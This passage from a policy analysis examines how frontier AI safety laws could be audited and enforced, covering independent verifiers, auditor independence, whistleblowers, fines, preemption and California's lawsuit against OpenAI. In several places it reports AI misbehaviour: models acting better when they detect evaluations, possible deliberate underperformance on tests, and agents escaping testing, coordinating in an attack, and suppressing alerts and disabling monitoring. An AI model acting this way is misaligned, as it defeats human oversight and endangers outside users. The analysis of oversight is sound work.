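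According to a summary by PolicyRisk, the developer would have 14 days to respond to an assessment, and the IVO would then have another seven days to give its opinion. Further reports would go to the Under Secretary of Commerce within 30 days.

### What the auditor still could not know

Even with full access, the auditor could not be certain that the logs were complete, because the company could have secretly run the test once more and deleted the result. If each answer took 5,000 tokens, the extra run would produce a million tokens. The example model described earlier uses 10^12 operations per token, so the run would take 10^18 operations. That is about 40 minutes on one H100 chip, which nobody would notice in the records of a cluster with 30,000 chips.

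The auditor also could not know from a written test how much the model would help a beginner in a real laboratory. A controlled trial could provide better evidence, but it would take months. And someone might later find a better way of prompting the model, so a correct verdict could be out of date three months later.

Models can also behave differently when people test them. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) found that leading models could distinguish tests from ordinary use much better than chance, though less well than people could. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily change its behaviour, but in other experiments some models misbehaved less when they appeared to recognise one. Good test results may therefore exaggerate how well a model behaves in ordinary use.

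This is a bigger problem for tests of behaviour than for tests of knowledge, though a model could also deliberately answer knowledge questions badly. Auditors can make their tests look more like ordinary work and compare the results with records of what the model did for real users. METR staff used such records in their August investigation of the Hugging Face attack and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, which no test score would have revealed.

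### Who pays, who chooses and who licenses

An auditor who depends on a company for income has a reason to be lenient. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $52 million from the company in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing. Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal the following year. Congress then limited the other services auditors could sell to their clients and created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies.

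An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives better evidence on how to design the checks. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied factories that normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For randomly selected factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings.

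These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories began to pollute less. The experiment changed several rules at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from assigning auditors. Pollution is also much easier to recheck than the danger of an AI model. Still, the result is a strong reason not to let developers both choose and directly pay their auditors, as most of the American schemes would.

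| Scheme | Who pays? | Who chooses? | Who approves the checker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit | Developer | Developer | The law sets conditions on expertise and independence |
| FRONTIER Act audit, July text | Developer, regardless of the result | Developer | Nobody, but the auditor must show competence |
| FRONTIER Act IVO, July text | Developer | Developer | Commerce Department |
| ARI blueprint, once IVOs exist | Developer, through a fund run by the regulator | Developer picks one; the government may later assign another | Government, separately for each type of risk |
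| California's SB 813, as introduced | Developer | Developer | State Attorney General |

The July bill would bar a developer and its compliance auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and would not let the developer make payment depend on the findings. IVOs would have to disclose their funding and prove their independence from the AI industry. An auditor could still expect to lose next year's contract after a harsh report.

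Trahan's November outline moves towards guaranteeing IVOs access to records and having the government assign IVOs to companies. The guarantee may change little because the July text already grants access on request, but it could prevent arguments over which records are "reasonably necessary". Government assignment would be a bigger improvement because companies could no longer look for the most lenient IVO. The details will stay unsettled until Trahan publishes the full text.

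AB 1405, a bill introduced in California in 2025, would require AI auditors to join a state register and would let the public report misconduct by them. This would help developers avoid auditors with bad records, but registration is weak evidence of skill. SB 813, introduced the same year, would have the Attorney General approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would be voluntary, and certified developers could use it in their defence if sued over an injury.

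That legal advantage would encourage companies to seek certification, but also to choose the most lenient certifier. ARI's blueprint rules out any such protection for developers. It would also limit the share of an IVO's income that could come from one company and require both IVOs and government teams to rotate.

A limit on income is hard to apply in such a small industry. If no client could supply more than 25% of an IVO's income, an IVO with no other work would need at least four clients. If there were five developers and each hired one IVO, only one IVO could get enough clients, so there would be no competition. ARI's separate approvals for five types of risk would ease this problem. Five developers would then need 25 assessments, enough for as many as six IVOs with four clients each. ARI would also adjust the limit to the size of the market.

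The July bill would put some pressure on IVOs to be strict. The Commerce Department would have to revoke an IVO's licence if a model the IVO had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. An IVO might therefore protect itself by recommending every safeguard it could think of. But catastrophic failures are rare, so a careless IVO could keep its licence for years.

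According to PolicyRisk's summary, the bill would give IVOs broad immunity from lawsuits over harms they assess. ARI would allow limited protection while government staff examined the same risks, but would reduce it once the public relied mainly on the IVOs. This seems better, because new IVOs may struggle to buy insurance at first, but permanent immunity would remove a good reason for them to be careful.

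### Too few assessors, and too few methods

ARI says there is no healthy market in IVOs today. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which supports independent verifiers, argues that competition between them would help oversight keep up with the technology (quoted in Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *What They're Saying*). Trahan's office made a similar case for private organisations in June, calling them "inherently more agile than a federal regulator" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Private organisations can probably hire faster and pay more. But Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

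The amount of work is considerable. Suppose examiners check five developers on each of ARI's five types of risk twice a year, and each check takes six specialists two months:

5 × 5 × 2 × 6 × 2 = 600 months of work, or 50 full-time specialists

Employing 50 people to check the reports, at $300,000 each including overheads, would cost $15 million a year, excluding computing. That is one and a half times the current budget of the federal centre that tests models, but it is small compared with what developers spend, and fees from them could cover it. It may be harder to find 50 people who understand both frontier models and subjects such as virology, and who don't already work for a developer, than to raise the money.

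Under the July bill, the largest developers would have to hire an IVO to assess them, starting a year after the Commerce Department licensed one with room for a client. If no applicant qualified, the duty would never begin. The annual compliance audit has a fixed starting date, so it would probably come first. The bill would also require GAO to report each year on the IVO market and its independence.

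More staff would not solve the lack of methods that Khan pointed out in her critique of OpenAI's blueprint. AI auditors have no agreed standards for measuring how dangerous a model is, whereas financial auditors have them for measuring income. AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, has asked the FRONTIER Act's sponsors to clarify some of the audit rules.

Regulators can make checking easier by requiring developers to report information that an examiner can verify. ARI wants developers to report on how far AI has automated their own research, both every quarter and within four business days of a major change. The reports would mainly use figures that an examiner could compare with company records, such as the share of computing used for autonomous work, with estimates of the hours of human labour replaced only as a supplement. To assess human oversight, examiners would look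 at how much of the work was reviewed and whether reviewers had enough time and information to judge it.

### What employees can report

An employee may know about the deleted test in the biology example even if no auditor could find it. California protects employees who report a serious danger or a violation, but only if their jobs involve assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. This leaves out many workers, such as an engineer on another team who happens to see the deleted result. Large developers in California must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

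Illinois also bans retaliation against covered employees who report violations or serious dangers from catastrophic AI risk. It requires large developers to set up internal channels for anonymous reports and tell staff about their rights, according to National Law Review. In the European Union, the AI Act extends the general whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary in confidence, so ARI's criticism that it provides no avenue for whistleblowers is slightly too strong. But the Under Secretary would not have to read the report, and a misleading test result might not count as an incident. An employee would also need protection against dismissal, which a reporting channel does not provide.

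A separate federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would fill much of this gap by protecting current and former employees and independent contractors who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law or a company's failure to deal with a specific danger. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

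Obernolte sponsors the House version of the whistleblower bill, so the omission from the FRONTIER Act does not mean he opposes the idea. His bill went to the Education and Workforce Committee, which had not voted on it by 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026).

Contracts can also silence employees. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists reported it. A good law would cancel any contract term that stops someone from taking safety concerns to the government.

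Employees' reports cannot replace regular audits, because each employee usually sees only part of the company's work. Someone who reports a hidden test may not know that another team repeated it properly. An examiner who receives the report therefore needs the power to obtain the logs and question the people involved. ARI's blueprint provides for this by letting a whistleblower's report trigger a special examination.

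## What stands in the way of enforcement?

After an employee or auditor exposes a false report, officials still have to prove a violation and impose a penalty large enough to matter to the company. No court has yet decided a case under the state laws on frontier AI.

### Penalties that a large company can afford

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation. Violations include missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and failures to follow the developer's own framework. New York and Illinois cap fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The FRONTIER Act would allow $1 million for each day a violation continues. The European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

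In September 2026, Axios cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's revenue at nearly $70 billion a year. OpenAI has not confirmed this. If the figure is right:

$70 billion ÷ 525,600 minutes ≈ $133,000 a minute

$1 million ÷ $133,000 ≈ 7.5 minutes

The table compares the fines with the revenue of a company that size and of one at California's $500 million threshold for large developers.

| Maximum penalty | Equivalent revenue at $70 billion a year | Equivalent revenue at $500 million a year |
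|---|---|---|
| California: $1 million | 7.5 minutes | 17.5 hours |
| New York and Illinois, later violations: $3 million | 22.5 minutes | 53 hours |
| FRONTIER Act, 30-day violation: $30 million | 3.75 hours | 22 days |
| EU: 3% of turnover | 11 days, or $2.1 billion | At least 11 days |

The Commission bases its maximum fine on turnover from the previous financial year, so the maximum for a fast-growing company would be well below $2.1 billion, though still hundreds of times the American state fines.

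Suppose a proper test for biological risks would delay a model's release by two weeks, and the model would bring in $10 million of profit a day. The company would gain $140 million by skipping the test. If officials catch half of such violations, the fine would have to exceed $280 million to make skipping the test unprofitable on average. California's maximum fine is less than 1% of that, and the FRONTIER Act's daily fines would take more than nine months to add up to $280 million.

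A company has reasons to obey besides the threat of enforcement, since customers and investors may leave if it lies about a catastrophic risk. But those reasons are weakest when the company expects nobody to discover the lie.

Legislators have considered larger penalties and then dropped them. SB 1047 would have allowed fines of up to 10% of the cost of a model's training compute if a violation caused serious harm, and up to 30% for a repeat violation. New York's legislature passed maximum fines of $10 million and $30 million, but the governor negotiated them down to $1 million and $3 million. According to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025), California's 2025 law also lost liability provisions after lobbying by technology companies.

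A sensible scheme would keep small fixed fines for late paperwork and cap fines for concealment or a dangerous breach at a share of turnover. It should also cover every developer with duties. California's penalties apply only to large developers, so the well-funded laboratory described earlier would face no fine under the law for hiding a critical safety incident.

### Whose reading of the framework counts?

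OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, about five weeks after California's law took effect. As a precaution, the company treated it as having "High" hacking ability under its framework, a level it had not assigned to any earlier model. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour at that level, and that OpenAI had broken the law by not putting them in place.

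OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for a model that could also work on its own for long periods. It did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex could do so. No court has ruled on the allegation.

The dispute shows how hard it is to enforce a promise that the company wrote itself. The law requires a developer to follow its framework but does not specify who interprets unclear passages. If the developer does, it can choose a convenient reading just before a release. Secrecy was not the main problem, because the framework and the model's release date were public.

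Courts usually read an ambiguous insurance policy against the insurer that drafted it, and a regulator could read developers' frameworks the same way. It could also require developers to publish any new interpretation some weeks before they rely on it, so that critics have time to object. Minimum requirements set by the Under Secretary, which the FRONTIER Act would allow, would also help because officials would then have written part of the standard.

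### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents involving its agents. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* calls the case the first that a state has brought over the attacks.

The front page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists two legal grounds, the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53. Attorney General Bonta could still use SB 53 indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful" business practices and lets a plaintiff prove one by showing a breach of another statute. But SB 53 fits the attack poorly because nobody was injured. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*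 (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, has called its failure to cover the attack a mistake.

The state's unfair competition claim is mainly about deception. The state alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that the company broke its internal policies. In its nuisance claim, the state argues that the possible harm to businesses, public bodies and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

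According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. These losses of control may not all have been attacks on outsiders. California seems to have learned the figure through its investigation, not through the reports that SB 53 requires, which suggests that the power to ask questions may be more useful than a narrow duty to report.

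Bonta and OpenAI disagree about how well the company answered those questions, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Bonta says the company replied to his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had engaged "constructively" with Bonta's office and would continue to. He also said the suit seemed to single OpenAI out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published.

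Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the questions and the answers. A company may have good reason to redact a message describing a customer's unrepaired security flaw, but it can also redact messages to hide its own negligence. California can ask a judge to enforce an investigative subpoena, and the lawsuit now gives it the usual right to demand documents and question witnesses under oath, but both processes take time. The Commission has a quicker remedy because it can fine a developer for an incomplete or misleading answer without first proving that the developer broke a safety rule.

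No court has ruled on any of Bonta's claims. Nuisance claims against manufacturers have had mixed results in California. An appeals court upheld one against makers of lead paint in 2017, but a trial judge rejected one against opioid companies in 2021. Bonta's task may be easier in one respect, because OpenAI ran the tests itself, whereas the paint and opioid companies sold products that other people used.

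The Unfair Competition Law allows a penalty of $2,500 per violation for each defendant, and the state has named two OpenAI entities. If a judge counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

That would be about three minutes of OpenAI's reported revenue. The total could be much larger if the judge counted every misleading statement that reached a customer. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of surgical mesh. The penalty was only $1,250 per violation, but the court counted roughly 240,000 violations. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits it made from the alleged misconduct, though it may be hard to show which profits came from careless testing.

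Bonta has built part of his case on OpenAI's own disclosures. The complaint cites the company's October report that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Other developers may conclude that it's safer to publish less. Officials could reduce that risk by seeking lower penalties from companies that disclose promptly, and by investigating at least as hard when a company discloses nothing as when it does disclose.

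Other states also rely on general consumer law. Alabama's attorney general is investigating whether OpenAI broke the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). In November, four non-profits prepared a suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's Unfair Competition Law (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). A private plaintiff under that law must show that it lost money or property, which will be difficult for a group that mainly complains of future risk. SB 53 would not help the non-profits, since only the Attorney General can sue under it.

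General consumer law is flexible, but a company can't easily tell in advance what it requires. A clear rule on containing and monitoring agents would be fairer to developers, and breaches would be easier to prove. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it.

### Orders to fix or stop something

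A fine comes after the violation, and a lawsuit can take years. Developers replace their models every few months, so a judge may rule on a model that nobody uses any more. Officials who find a serious danger need a faster way to deal with it.

In August 2026 a group of state attorneys general sent OpenAI a letter demanding that it stop the kind of tests that had led to the Hugging Face attack until it showed it could run them safely. SB 53 gives no official the power to pause a test or withdraw a model, so to force either, California has to ask a judge for an order under other laws, as it is now doing.

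The European Commission has had a fuller set of powers since August 2026. It can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, and it can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. If it finds a serious systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market, and it can fine a developer that refuses. But these powers mostly apply to models offered in Europe, so they would do little about an unreleased model that escapes during a test in California.

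Congress could create two kinds of order. A corrective order would give a developer a deadline to fix a fault, such as 30 days to repair its monitoring system. An emergency order would stop a specific activity immediately. The shutdown power in the AI Kill Switch Act would be a strong version of an emergency order.

An emergency power is dangerous if officials misuse it or make a mistake. They might switch off a model that a hospital depends on, and an administration could threaten a shutdown to punish a company it disliked. For comparison, the American Securities and Exchange Commission can suspend trading in a share without going to court first, but only for up to ten business days. A similar limit would suit AI, with a judge deciding on any extension. The order should also be as narrow as possible. After the Hugging Face attack, for example, officials could have stopped OpenAI's hacking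 tests without interrupting the products its customers used.

### Which government is in charge?

State officials could lose their authority over frontier AI before they have used it much. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome and to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, which takes an Act of Congress or a court ruling that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal law. But the threat of a federal lawsuit and lost money may discourage states from passing new rules or enforcing existing ones.

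Congress has so far refused to impose a general block on state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing them from a budget bill. When supporters tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill, 36 attorneys general from both parties objected, according to *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025).

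The July version of the FRONTIER Act is narrower than those attempts, since it would displace only state laws on frontier safety and would replace them with federal duties. Companies can fairly argue that when a developer trains one model for the whole country, it gains nothing from explaining that model to three states in three formats, and the public gains little. But if the federal office turned out to be weak or unwilling to act, no state could act in its place.

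Under Trahan's November plan, federal law would displace only weaker state laws. This would keep the states as a backstop, but someone would have to decide what "weaker" means. California's 15-day deadline for most incidents is weaker than the federal bill's 72 hours. But California's framework has to cover the risks of internal use separately, which the July bill does not require. If courts compared the laws as a whole, a single clause might decide whether all of California's law survived. Comparing one duty at a time would be more predictable, but it would be better still if the bill named the state provisions it displaces.

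Congress should also say whether general laws, such as those in Bonta's suit, still apply. A clause that preserves them may not be enough. In 2000 the Supreme Court held in *Geier v. American Honda* that federal car-safety rules barred a lawsuit over a missing airbag, even though the statute said that complying with those rules did not exempt anyone from liability. Unless the wording is very clear, a developer such as OpenAI could argue that a federal safety standard protects it from lawsuits in the same way.

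### Free speech and trade secrets

Companies can also argue that the Constitution bars governments from making them publish information. The main test so far is xAI's challenge to AB 2013, a California law that has required developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data since January 2026. xAI argues that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak, and the Fifth Amendment's ban on taking property without compensation by destroying the value of its trade secrets. The company calls its datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

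In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013 while the case continued. He found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, The American Bazaar reports. The decision did not settle whether the law is constitutional. OpenAI and Anthropic have posted their summaries without suing, but Sokhansanj, in an Institute for Law & AI commentary, expects that companies could use the same arguments against other transparency laws. Simpson notes in *xAI v. Bonta* that xAI also sued Colorado over its AI Act in April.

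American courts usually let a government require a business to disclose plain facts about its products, such as ingredients, if the duty isn't too burdensome. They are much more suspicious of a law that makes a business give an opinion on a controversial subject. A 2022 California law required social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation. X, then a sister company of xAI, failed to get an injunction against the law from a trial judge, but an appeals court reversed that decision in 2024, and California later agreed not to enforce the disputed parts. Bernal's ruling is encouraging for California but could also be reversed on appeal.

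Keeping reports confidential doesn't entirely avoid the problem. Also in 2024, the same appeals court blocked a California law requiring companies to assess whether their online services might expose children to harmful content, even though only the state would have received the assessments.

Frontier AI laws require developers to disclose plain facts, such as the date of a test, the score, the number of runs and the theft of weights. They also require a summary of how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe, which is closer to an opinion. Supporters of the laws can reply that the social media cases concerned what people may say online, while these laws concern weapons and cyberattacks. They can add that drug companies have long had to describe the risks of their products. Their view seems the better one, but no appeals court has yet applied it to frontier AI.

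Legislators can improve their chances in court by asking for facts wherever possible and stating the public danger that each disclosure addresses. AB 2013 is weaker in this respect than SB 53 because it was meant partly to help consumers compare products, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. A severability clause would limit the damage from a defeat by keeping the rest of a law in force if a court strikes down one part.

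The Fifth Amendment claim depends partly on what the government promised. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a pesticide company's test data could be property. The government might owe compensation if it had guaranteed secrecy when the company submitted the data and then disclosed them, but not if the company had submitted them in return for permission to sell the pesticide, knowing that officials might disclose them. A disclosure law is therefore safer if it specifies from the start what will become public.

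Companies can also use trade secrecy without going to court, by making the redactions discussed earlier. Once a regulator has the full version of a framework, a judge or independent reviewer could privately settle disputes over redactions within a few weeks.

### Too few people to enforce the rules

The FRONTIER Act would give its new Under Secretary a great deal to do but says little about the staff who would do it. Suppose five developers each send the office four summaries of internal risks, two IVO reports, one audit and one framework a year. That makes 40 documents. If two specialists spend three weeks on each:

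40 × 2 × 3 = 240 weeks of work, or about five full-time staff

Five people would cover only the reading. The same office would also review incident reports, license IVOs, keep the register, revise the thresholds and investigate suspected violations. One serious dispute could take more people than reading all the routine documents. California's complaint against OpenAI names eight state lawyers besides Bonta, and they will also need technical experts to examine the agents' logs.

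The shortage of money is easier to fix than the shortage of qualified people. Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration has charged drug companies fees that pay for staff to review their products. Congress could charge frontier AI developers similar fees, and even $50 million a year would be less than 0.1% of OpenAI's reported revenue. The fee should be compulsory and not depend on the outcome of a review, or officials might worry about upsetting the companies that pay them. A fee alone would not produce enough qualified people, who are as scarce for regulators as they are for auditors.

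California Attorney General Rob Bonta has been building up his office's work on AI, but not every state can afford its own specialists. States could share them. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, describes 15 states already acting together. They could agree on one set of technical questions and divide the work, so that the developer wouldn't have to answer 15 versions.

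Europe has clearer powers but little experience of using them. The Commission's AI Office is still making its first requests for information. Starting with a request can save effort, because the answer may resolve a concern without a formal case. But the AI Office will have to show that it can tell a good answer from a bad one, and that it will fine companies that don't cooperate. Its first few cases will probably influence developers more than the 3% maximum fine does.

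### Developers and laboratories out of reach

A fine works only if the company has something to lose in the country that imposes it. A Chinese developer with no office, customers or bank account in the United States could ignore a penalty from California, and a Chinese court would be unlikely to enforce it. American officials also cannot inspect the developer's computers or interview its staff.

The European Union partly deals with this by requiring most foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU before they offer a model there. The representative keeps the technical documents and answers the AI Office's questions. A developer that refuses can lose access to the EU market, which matters greatly to a company that sells subscriptions. American law could also put duties on domestic cloud companies that host foreign models, since officials can reach their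 staff and assets.

Enforcement works poorly once a developer has published a model's weights, because a withdrawal order would not remove the copies people had already downloaded. The developer may also have earned nothing from the model, which makes a fine based on turnover less useful. Regulators can effectively enforce a safety rule for such a model only before its release, so they should require the developer to submit test results before publishing the weights. This requirement would not bind a foreign developer that never requests anything from American or European officials.

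In biotechnology, the penalties don't reach many of the relevant researchers and firms, because NSTM-6 and the July policy on dangerous research bind only those who take federal money. If a university receives $300 million a year in federal life-science grants, a five-year ban on that funding would cost it $1.5 billion, but a private firm without federal funding would lose nothing for the same violation.

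A penalty that large may also be hard to use. Officials would hesitate to close hundreds of unrelated research projects just because one laboratory bought DNA from the wrong supplier. Universities know this, so smaller steps, such as suspending one laboratory's grant or requiring an outside inspector for a year, would be more believable threats.

For private firms, the penalty has to depend on the material or the activity, as it already does under the select agent rules. Anyone who knowingly keeps a listed pathogen without registering can go to prison for up to five years, regardless of who funds the research. Congress could apply the same principle to DNA suppliers and benchtop synthesizers by fining suppliers that skip the checks and reserving prosecution for people who deliberately evade them. Suppliers abroad would remain harder to punish, but customs officials could keep a list of companies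 that had repeatedly refused to screen and turn away their shipments.
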